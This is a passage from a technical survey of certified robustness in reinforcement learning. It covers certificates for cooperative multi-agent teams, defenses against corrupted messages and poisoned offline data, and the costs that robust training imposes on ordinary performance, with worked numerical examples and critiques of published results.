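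The objection about altered inputs is weaker for an agent that computes a certificate around each reading as it runs, because that certificate also covers the true state if the reading is within ε of it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker is limited to the certified size. For a robot, whether that limit holds depends on the sensor's largest possible error and on whether an attacker can make larger changes to the readings before they reach the policy.

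## Multi-agent and offline reinforcement learning

The certificates so far protect a single agent, usually one that learned by acting in its environment. In a team, an attacker can mislead one agent to harm the others. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, cannot find out what happens after it acts on a false observation.

### From one agent to a team

Suppose four delivery robots share a narrow corridor, and each observes only its own surroundings. If a false reading makes one robot enter too early, it blocks the corridor for the other three, even though their own readings are exact. The certificates computed for them along the clean episode no longer apply, because the team is in a different state.

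The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five actions, four robots have 625 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. Training methods for cooperative teams therefore give each agent its own Q-values. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' values to get the team's, and QMIX combines them with another neural network.

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) developed what they describe as the first certificates for teams of cooperating agents. At each step, they add Gaussian noise to all the observations 10,000 times, and each agent takes the action it chose most often. They then compute each agent's certified radius with CROP's formula, replacing average Q-values with bounds on the probabilities of the agent's two most frequent actions.

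At σ = 0.1, an agent that splits its choices 90% to 10% has a certified radius of 0.128, and one that splits them 60% to 40% has a radius of 0.025. A team of these two agents has a radius of 0.025, the smaller of the two, because the joint action changes if either agent's action changes. Counting joint actions directly would be simpler, but each joint action quickly becomes rare as agents are added. If ten agents each independently choose their most frequent action 90% of the time, all ten do so in only 35% of the samples.

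### Testing many agents at once

As in CROP's tree search, the chance of a false certificate grows with the number of tests, and a team needs one test per agent at every step. Mu and colleagues set α, the error probability of a single test, to 1% for teams, so with four agents the chance of at least one false certificate is up to 4% per step. Dividing α by the number of tests brings the overall chance back to at most α but makes certificates harder to obtain.

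Mu and colleagues use a less strict correction at each step, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For every agent, they compute a p-value, which is small when the samples are strong evidence that the favorite action has a probability of at least one half. They sort the N p-values from smallest to largest. The first k agents pass, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N. For example, if α is 0.01 and four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so three agents pass. Dividing α by four would apply the 0.0025 threshold to every agent, and only one would pass.

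The extra certificates have a weaker guarantee because the procedure limits only the expected share of false certificates among those it issues. A team certificate fails if even one of those certificates is false.

Mu and colleagues make a second adjustment, which is harder to defend. Because one agent's change of action may not affect the team's reward, they multiply each p-value by the agent's importance. They measure importance as the difference between the team's Q-value and its average over the actions that agent chooses under noise. An unimportant agent can then pass the test with weaker evidence, and the product is no longer a p-value. Importance is also in units of reward, so under the published formula, multiplying every reward by ten could change which agents pass. Agents that fail are excluded, and the team's radius is the smallest among the rest. If any agent is excluded, that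 radius does not guarantee that the joint action stays the same.

### A lower bound on the team's reward

Mu and colleagues bound the reward of a whole episode with a tree search, as CROP does. The search follows only an agent's top-ranked action if the agent passes the test, but also follows its second-ranked action if it fails, so three agents that fail at the same step produce eight joint actions. As with CROP, the lowest total reward on any branch is a bound only if the game is deterministic and its starting state is known.

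Allowing two actions gives a much larger radius. If an agent goes left in 55% of the samples, right in 40% and stops in 5%, the algorithm's formula gives a radius of about 0.13σ for "left" alone and 1.64σ for "left or right".

The second figure is too high because it ensures only that left and right together keep a probability of one half. They could then have 29% and 21%, which would make "stop" the most frequent action at 50%. Requiring two thirds instead would fix this, because either left or right would then have at least a third. The radius in the example would fall to 1.21σ.

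The table gives results for two grid games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. Each cell lists the certified radius, the certified return and the return under a gradient attack. The radii may be somewhat too large where the search relied on two-action steps.

| Team | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 0.012 / 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.031 / 79.84 / 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 0.014 / 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.038 / 19.96 / 19.96 |
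| VDN, Switch | 0.015 / 19.4 / 19.4 | 0.036 / 14.0 / 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 0.017 / −20 / −20 | 0.038 / −20 / −20 |

The bounds are close to what the attack achieved. The QMIX teams have slightly larger radii but much lower returns, and on Switch the certificate covers a return of −20. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent use a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one. This is consistent with the Checkers results, where one VDN agent was always much more robust than the other. However, two small games are weak evidence for a general difference.

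Policy smoothing can also certify a team, because its theorem holds for any policy and any environment. One can treat the team as a single agent that receives all the observations. If an adversary can shift each of N observations by ε at each of H steps, its total budget is ε√(NH). With four agents, 50 steps and ε = 0.01, the budget is 0.14. A team that wins 90% of its games with noise of σ = 0.1 would still win at least 45% of them under attack, before any allowance for sampling error. This bound requires neither a search nor a test for each agent, but it weakens with the square root of the team's size and does not certify individual actions.

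### Corrupted messages

Agents in a team often send each other messages, which an attacker may be able to alter more easily than their sensors. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, consider an attacker who can replace up to C of the N − 1 messages an agent receives, with no limit ε on the size of the change, but cannot alter the agent's own observation.

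Their defense, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), trains a policy that receives only k randomly chosen messages at a time. During operation, the agent runs this policy on every possible subset of k messages. It takes the most common answer if the actions are discrete, or the median of each coordinate if they are continuous. C must be less than half of N − 1, and the median also requires that more than half of the subsets contain no corrupted message:

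(N−1−C choose k) > ½ · (N−1 choose k).

With nine agents, each receives eight messages. If two messages are corrupt and k = 2, 15 of the 28 subsets are clean, so the condition holds because that is more than half. It fails if an attacker corrupts a third message. With two corrupt messages it also fails at k = 3, where only 20 of 56 subsets are clean. At k = 1 it holds whenever fewer than half of the messages are corrupt, but the policy then decides from only one message at a time.

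For discrete actions, the winning action must also receive more votes than there are tainted subsets, which here means at least 14. This ensures that at least one of its votes came from a clean subset. The agent can check this condition at every step.

This guarantee is weaker than one that the action will stay the same. Suppose seven clean subsets vote for left, seven for right and one for stop. An attacker who adds 13 votes for stop makes it win with 14. With continuous actions, the median lies between the lowest and highest values from the clean subsets. Sun and colleagues argue that this is usually safe, since a car that could drive at 40 or 50 miles per hour can also drive at 45. But if a car can avoid a pillar by steering either left or right, steering between the two would make it crash.

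The guarantees on returns have similar limits. For discrete actions, if both conditions hold at every step, the attacked return cannot fall below the lowest return the policy could get from random clean subsets. This minimum is taken over all possible episodes, so it can be low even when the average return is high. For continuous actions, the bound subtracts a term that depends on how much the actions in the clean range differ in their effects. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and these actions change the transition probabilities by a total of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 99 out of a maximum return of 100.

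AME did much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Sun and colleagues trained nine agents to collect food and ten to manage inventories, with k = 2. Learned attackers that corrupted one or two messages hardly lowered the victim's return. With three corrupted messages, which the guarantee does not cover, AME still beat ordinary training and alternating training against a learned attacker. Agents trained with those two methods sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

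### Is there a best team policy?

Han and colleagues studied what a team can achieve when every agent has its own adversary. As with a single agent, there may be no policy that is best from every state. They also concluded that there may be no Nash equilibrium from every state, in which no agent or adversary gains by changing only its own policy.

Their counterexample has two agents and two states. In S1, the team earns a reward of 1 and stays there if both agents choose the same action. Otherwise it earns nothing and moves to S2. In S2, it earns 1 and stays if the actions differ, and otherwise earns nothing and moves to S1. The adversaries can make each state look like the other, so the agents cannot reliably match in S1 and differ in S2.

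But this game does have such an equilibrium, in which both agents flip fair coins. Their actions then match half the time, and no agent or adversary can change that alone. The return is 50 from both states at γ = 0.99. This equilibrium is poor, because the agents can guarantee 100 from S1 and 99 from S2 by always choosing the same action.

The theorem is still true. One can prove it by taking the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues and adding a second agent whose actions have no effect. An equilibrium from every state would give the first agent a single policy with the highest worst-case return from every state, but no such policy exists in that example.

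Han and colleagues also developed RMA3C, a training method in which each agent learns alongside an adversary, but it provides no certificate. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, the agents' average return under learned adversaries was −401, compared with −516 to −572 for three other methods. Without perturbations, those methods scored between −382 and −391. The adversaries came from RMA3C's own training, and a new attacker trained against the final agents might reduce their return further.

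### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded states, actions and rewards without acting in the environment. This suits fields such as health care, where trial and error can harm people. The main difficulty is estimating the values of actions missing from the records. An online agent that overrates an action tries it, gets a low reward and corrects the estimate. Offline training can't correct the error this way, and it favors the actions with the highest estimates. Most offline methods are therefore conservative and lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

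Perturbed observations make offline training harder because they may lie outside the dataset too. SA-DQN and SA-PPO also evaluate their networks on observations that never occurred, but their agents can practice with the resulting policy in the environment. Simply smoothing the values offline can be dangerous. For example, if every recorded car stayed at least a meter from a cliff edge, smoothing would extend the high values of those safe positions closer to the edge, where there is no data to correct them.

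*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) combines smoothing with conservative value estimates. It trains ten Q-networks and searches near each recorded observation s for the observation ŝ that most changes the value of the recorded action a. With δ = Q(ŝ,a) − Q(s,a), the penalty is (1 − τ)δ² if δ is positive and τδ² if it is negative, where τ is at most 0.5. At τ = 0.2, the penalty is 3.2 for an overestimate of 2 and 0.8 for an underestimate of 2.

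A second loss lowers the values of the actions the policy would take on perturbed observations, in proportion to how much the ten networks disagree. If three networks estimated a value as 4, 5 and 9, for example, the standard deviation would be 2.16, and training would push each estimate toward a target 2.16 lower. Networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the values near the cliff edge would fall. A third loss discourages changes in the policy's action distribution under perturbation, much as in SA-PPO.

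On three simulated robots, RORL's return fell more slowly than that of two other offline methods under attacks of up to ε = 0.3. In a test on Walker2d, the loss on unfamiliar observations and actions mattered most and smoothing the Q-values mattered least, perhaps because using ten networks already makes the estimates fairly smooth.

RORL does not certify its policies against perturbed observations. It searches for bad observations by sampling and gradient steps, which can miss the worst one, and its tests did not include a learned adversary. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the optimum, but the bound accounts for limited data in a simplified linear setting, not for attacks on the observations.

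Bound propagation could still provide per-step certificates for an offline policy, since it needs only the network's weights. A certificate on the return is harder to get, because policy smoothing requires thousands of test episodes and tree searches require a simulator, which an offline project may lack.

### Poisoned training data

Certificates developed specifically for offline learning mostly address poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the recordings and the trained agent later receives correct observations. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits the damage by dividing the data. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of u groups, based only on that trajectory's contents. *COPA* trains a separate sub-policy on each group, and the sub-policies vote on every action.

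Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. Suppose nine sub-policies cast six votes for braking, two for steering left and one for steering right. The attacker does the most harm by switching votes from braking to steering left.

| Changed sub-policies | Brake | Left | Right | Action |
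|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | brake |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | left |

Each changed vote reduces the margin by two, so K changes cannot alter the action if the original margin is more than 2K. The margin here is 4, which certifies braking against one added or removed trajectory. Two changes could produce a tie, in which case the action depends on the tie-breaking rule.

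This rule also limits certification to 24 changes when there are 50 sub-policies, even if the vote is unanimous and however large the dataset is. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves less data for each sub-policy.

COPA can also add up votes over several recent states, which helps when the right action rarely changes. Suppose braking beats left by only 5 votes to 4 now but won 8 to 1 in each of the previous three states. The combined margin is 22. Each corrupted sub-policy can change four votes and close the gap by up to 8, so braking still wins even if two sub-policies are corrupted. With the current vote alone, one corrupted sub-policy could change the result. In experiments, adding up votes made agents more robust on Freeway. On Breakout and a simulated highway, where the best action changes more often, voting on the current state alone often did better.

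To compute a lower bound on the return, COPA searches over every action that K changed votes could cause, assuming a deterministic environment. The search allows a different set of K sub-policies to be corrupted at each state, although a real attack corrupts the same ones for the whole episode. The bound is therefore valid but can be lower than the true worst case.

Counting whole trajectories is a crude measure of tampering. Altering a single step in each of 30 trajectories counts as 60 changes under COPA. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates attacks on whole trajectories, which happen during data collection, from attacks on individual transitions in a finished dataset. It certifies both the stability of single actions and a lower bound on the expected return.

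Neither defense certifies the agent against false observations during operation. A COPA policy trained on clean data could still lose a game if a change of one brightness level flipped enough votes. The voting rule could, however, cover both threats. If bound propagation certifies some sub-policies' votes against every perturbation within ε, one can count the others as already corrupted. With U uncertified sub-policies, the action is safe against K changes to the training data combined with any perturbation within ε if the margin is more than 2(K + U). In the braking example, a margin of 4 would cover one uncertified sub-policy, but only if the training data were unaltered.

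## What certified robustness costs in ordinary performance

Many agents will rarely or never face an attacker, so a robust agent that does much worse on exact observations may not be worth having. The table compares clean returns, meaning returns on exact observations. Within each row, one team tested all the agents, and a dash marks a method that team did not test. "SA" means SA-DQN on the first three games and SA-PPO on the robots.

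| Task | Tested by | Ordinary | SA | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Oikarinen and colleagues | 33.9 | 30.0 | 33.2 | – |
| BankHeist | Oikarinen and colleagues | 1,326 | 1,238 | 1,350 | – |
| RoadRunner | Oikarinen and colleagues | 43,390 | 45,870 | 44,495 | – |
| CoinRun, training levels | Oikarinen and colleagues | 8.3 | – | 7.1 | – |
| Jumper, training levels | Oikarinen and colleagues | 8.7 | – | 6.6 | – |
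| Hopper | Oikarinen and colleagues | 2,741 | 3,585 | 3,738 | – |
| Hopper | Li and colleagues | 3,081 | 3,518 | 3,254 | 3,629 |
| Walker2d | Oikarinen and colleagues | 3,635 | 3,776 | 5,252 | – |
| Walker2d | Li and colleagues | 4,662 | 4,875 | 2,531 | 4,226 |
| HalfCheetah | Oikarinen and colleagues | 5,566 | 4,175 | 4,724 | – |
| HalfCheetah | Li and colleagues | 5,048 | 4,780 | 4,739 | 4,723 |
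| Ant | Li and colleagues | 5,381 | 5,367 | 4,358 | 4,069 |
| Humanoid | Zhang and colleagues | 5,271 | 6,624 | – | – |

Robust training lowered the clean return in 15 of the 27 comparisons and raised it in the other 12, though some of the differences are negligible. The training budgets match except on the Atari games. There, SA-DQN trained for 6 million frames in total, while RADIAL trained for 4.5 million frames starting from an ordinary agent that had already trained for 6 million.

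The measured effect on clean return can depend heavily on who ran the experiment. On Walker2d, RADIAL's clean return was 44% above ordinary PPO's in one team's tests and 46% below it in another team's. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's clean return was 25% below PPO's in one set of tests and 5% below it in the other.

Comparing scores across papers can mislead even more. On BankHeist, the uncertified version of RS-DQN scored 239, above its own baseline of 222, and the certified version scored 31% below that baseline. Compared with the BankHeist scores in the table, however, the uncertified version's 239 looks like a loss of four fifths.

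Researchers also select the runs they report. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per method and reported the one with the median return under attack, so that agent's clean return may not be typical. They tried several penalty weights for each robust method, so each had more chances to do well than the ordinary baseline.

### What a gain means

If robust training raises the clean return, ordinary training must have failed to find the best policy, since it could have learned the better one too. This is plausible for Humanoid, which is hard to learn and has a state with 376 coordinates. Zhang and colleagues used settings that other researchers had tuned for ordinary PPO, so a poorly tuned baseline probably does not explain the 26% gain. With DDPG and convex relaxation, the penalty raised the clean return from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d and from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant, but lowered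 it slightly on Hopper.

A rise in clean return can hide the fact that the penalty rules out the best policy, because the penalty may also make learning easier.

A small loss in clean score can also hide a serious failure. On CoinRun's training levels, RADIAL lost only 14%, and attacks hardly changed its score. But Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* that always taking the same action earns a comparable score on CoinRun at any ε. RADIAL's result therefore does not show that the agent learned to use its observations robustly.

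### When the task forces a trade-off

In some tasks, no policy can be best both with and without attacks. Suppose a car approaches a pillar whose center is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1 meter to the car's left or right. Passing on the correct side earns a reward of 1, choosing the wrong side earns −10, and waiting for a better reading earns 0.6.

With exact readings, the best policy always picks a side and averages 1. If readings can be off by 0.1 meters, an adversary can reverse the choice in the 10% of cases closest to the center, and the average falls to −0.1. A cautious policy could wait whenever the reading is within 0.1 meters of the center. It would never choose the wrong side and would average at least 0.92 under attack. Without an attack, it would average 0.96, compared with 1 for the first policy.

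Any policy that never risks the wrong side has to wait on those readings, so better training cannot recover the missing 0.04. This loss is proportional to ε, so at an error of 1 centimeter it would be 0.004.

Such a conflict arises only when states less than 2ε apart need different actions. This is plausible for robots near obstacles but much less so for Atari at ε = 1/255. Policy smoothing also lowers ordinary performance at any ε because it adds noise.

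SA-DQN scored 30.0 on Freeway, while the RADIAL agent scored 33.2 on the same game and 33.25 on the greedy worst-case test. That test gives only an estimate, but these results suggest that a policy can be robust at this ε and still score more than 30. A conflict between robustness and ordinary performance therefore probably does not explain SA-DQN's lower score.

### When the loss asks for too much

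Loose bounds, which make the loss penalize changes that no real observation could cause, are a second possible reason for a low clean return.

SA-DQN's results on Freeway fit this explanation, since the clean score was 30.0 with convex relaxation and 33.9 with gradient search. But the agent trained with gradient search was much less robust, so it may have kept its clean score simply because its penalty was weaker. On RoadRunner, convex relaxation gave the higher clean score.

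Oikarinen and colleagues tested the effect of the bounds more directly by training RADIAL with both IBP and a tighter method, CROWN-IBP. The tighter bounds raised the clean score on Freeway from 33.2 to 34.0, but lowered it from 1,350 to 1,338 on BankHeist and from 44,495 to 35,240 on RoadRunner. SA-DQN was more sensitive to loose bounds. When trained with IBP, it still won every point on Pong but scored zero on BankHeist.

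The two losses also require different gaps between the values of actions. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN requires the best action's value to lead by 1 even when the true difference is smaller. If two actions are worth 5.0 and 4.9, the network can meet this requirement only by distorting its estimates. RADIAL would require a lead of 0.05, half the true difference. In an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward.

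RADIAL also fails if its margin is too strict. The next table gives clean scores for different margins, with each margin expressed as a share of the difference between the Q-values.

| Required margin | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,348 | 20,385 |
| 50% | 1,350 | 44,495 |
| 75% | 896 | 4,870 |

At 75%, the scores were the same under every attack up to 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was so strict that the agent fell back on a simple, low-reward policy. Their alternative loss for DQN, an upper bound on the ordinary loss under perturbation, gave a similar result on Freeway. The agent had a certificate at every step and scored 21.75 with or without attacks, as one would expect if it ignored the traffic.

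### When training gets stuck

Training may not reach the optimum even if the ordinary and robust optima coincide, as they do in the intrinsic SA-MDP. Li and colleagues use this to explain why training against the strongest adversary lowered their robots' clean return so much, with losses ranging from 32% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah.

Policy-gradient training adjusts the network in whatever direction raises the return. It can stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and no very small change helps, even if a much better policy exists elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training approaches such points. Over K updates, the average squared gradient falls toward a limit set by the adversary's imprecision, and the excess over that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Their proof requires the return to rise in every direction away from the adversary's best perturbation.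 This condition fails if, for example, one coordinate of the observation has no effect on the action.

Ordinary training converges to stationary points at the same rate, so the theorem does not explain why adversarial training should find worse ones. To explain this, Li and colleagues look at how an adversary changes the returns of the policies that training passes through. Suppose training has to pass through four policies in order.

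| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Return under the strongest attack | 35 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

Ordinary training improves at every step and reaches D, the best policy both with and without an attack. Training on the attacked return stops at A because the policies between A and D are fragile, and moving to B would lower the return under attack.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in their two-state example, where about a third of the starting policies led to a poor stationary point. They also constructed a task in which removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies into separate parts. These examples are small, so they show what can happen but don't prove that it happens on HalfCheetah.

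### BARPO: a weaker adversary

BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization) is meant to make robust training easier. The inner level chooses an adversary according to some criterion, and the outer level trains the policy to earn a high return against it. The adversary can range from one that changes nothing, which makes this ordinary training, to the strongest one, which minimizes the policy's return.

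BARPO's adversary falls between these extremes. It looks for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. It may use the full ε, but it does not choose the change that reduces return the most. In the example, it might lower B only to 45 and C to 55, which would leave a path from A to D.

SA-PPO searches for false observations but uses them only to compute a penalty, whereas BARPO trains on the return the agent earns when it acts on them.

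Li and colleagues justify the weaker adversary with a theorem about attacks found by gradient steps on the return. For small changes, such an attack lowers the return by at least an amount proportional to the KL divergence it causes. The theorem does not show that the largest divergence causes the largest loss, and learned attacks often do far more harm than the attack that most changes the action. But an adversary may be useful in training because it misses the worst attack.

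The full method also adds the ordinary training objective. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported medians. The table gives the clean return, followed by the lowest return under six attacks, two of which are learned.

| Robot | Strongest adversary | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
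| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO beat training against the strongest adversary by both measures on every robot. Compared with ordinary PPO, its clean return was 4% lower on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Ant, and higher on the other two robots.

The ordinary objective accounts for part of this. Without it, BARPO's clean return was still about twice that of training against the strongest adversary, but about 28% below ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah and 32% below on Ant. But adding the objective reduced the lowest return under attack on Walker2d from about 3,470 to 2,699.

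Adding the ordinary objective to training against the strongest adversary also improves ordinary performance. On HalfCheetah, it raised the clean return from 1,412 to 4,997, while the lowest attacked return stayed near 1,090. Most of the 72% loss in clean return therefore brought no measurable robustness. Part of the reason may be that the original agent had trained only on perturbed observations. On Hopper, an agent trained that way had a return of 3,156 under one attack but only 2,101 on unperturbed observations.

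These large losses came from BARPO and from training against the strongest adversary, neither of which uses proven bounds, so certified training did not cause them. In the same tests, SA-PPO kept at least 95% of ordinary PPO's clean return on every robot.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could try to distinguish between the three explanations by taking a robust agent with a low clean return and looking for another agent with a higher clean return and a worst-case return at least as high. If they found one, they could compute its loss under the objective used to train the first agent.

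- If no better agent exists, the task forces the trade-off.
- If a better agent exists and has a lower loss, the original training got stuck.
- If a better agent exists but has a higher loss, the loss itself is at fault, because its bounds are too loose or its margin is too strict.

On HalfCheetah, BARPO's agent earns a higher return under attack than the agent trained against the strongest adversary. Since that agent was also trained for a high return under attack, its training evidently settled on a suboptimal policy. A stronger attack could still change this conclusion.

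RADIAL's agent appears to be better than SA-DQN's on Freeway, which suggests that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance is avoidable there. Computing SA-DQN's loss on RADIAL's agent would show whether SA-DQN's training failed to minimize that loss or the loss itself favors a worse agent.

Failing to find a better agent would not prove that none exists. But in a small task such as the pillar example, one can calculate the best possible policies and measure exactly how much ordinary performance must be given up for robustness.

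### Raising ε gradually

Like SA-DQN, most certified methods begin training with little or no perturbation. For games including CoinRun and Jumper, Oikarinen and colleagues used ordinary training for the first 2.5 million of 25 million steps. They then raised ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1/255, first exponentially and then linearly.

For larger perturbations, Wu and Vorobeychik developed bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL). A curriculum trains on easy cases before hard ones, here by raising ε by 1/255 per phase. A simple curriculum trains once per phase and continues from the result, so one bad run can harm every later phase. BCL trains up to three or five agents per phase, all starting from the best agent so far, and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the clean return plus the average attacked return at the current and previous ε. BCL can also skip levels of ε that the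 agent already withstands.

The next table gives clean scores followed by the lowest score under four gradient-based attacks. Both curricula use RADIAL's loss on Freeway and BankHeist, but on Pong they train on attacked frames.

| Game | ε | RADIAL | Simple curriculum | BCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 10/255 | 33.2 / 17.1 | 33.5 / 9.7 | 33.1 / 33.4 |
| BankHeist | 10/255 | 1,350 / 0 | 1,272 / 60 | 1,226 / 1,224 |
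| Pong | 20/255 | 21 / −21 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |

BCL greatly increased robustness with no loss of clean score on Pong and almost none on Freeway. Without an attack, it scored 9% less than RADIAL on BankHeist. The attacks used to test robustness did not include a learned adversary. Some BCL agents trained with RADIAL's loss had gradients close to zero, which makes gradient attacks unreliable, so Wu and Vorobeychik added attacks that try 1,000 random starting points.

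The clearest evidence that a curriculum can reduce the loss in clean performance comes from Jumper. On its training levels without attacks, ordinary PPO scored 8.7 and RADIAL scored 6.6. Wu and Vorobeychik also trained nine agents on attacks of a single size, between 10/255 and 40/255, and these scored 6.0 to 7.6. Three BCL agents that started from ordinary PPO scored 8.7 to 9.1, and still scored 6.0 to 7.8 under attacks of 40/255. The other agents' losses were therefore not necessary for robustness on this task, at least as far as gradient attacks can show. But each BCL agent trained for four phases of 25 million steps, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

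BCL needs a lot of computation. On Pong, the version that never skips a level used 66 training runs of 4.5 million frames each, about 300 million in total. Skipping levels reduced this to about 19 runs, or 87 million frames, compared with 6 million for SA-DQN. A curriculum can also damage an agent that already plays well. On RoadRunner, Wu and Vorobeychik had to divide the learning rate by 1,000 in the last stage to prevent a large drop in the clean score.
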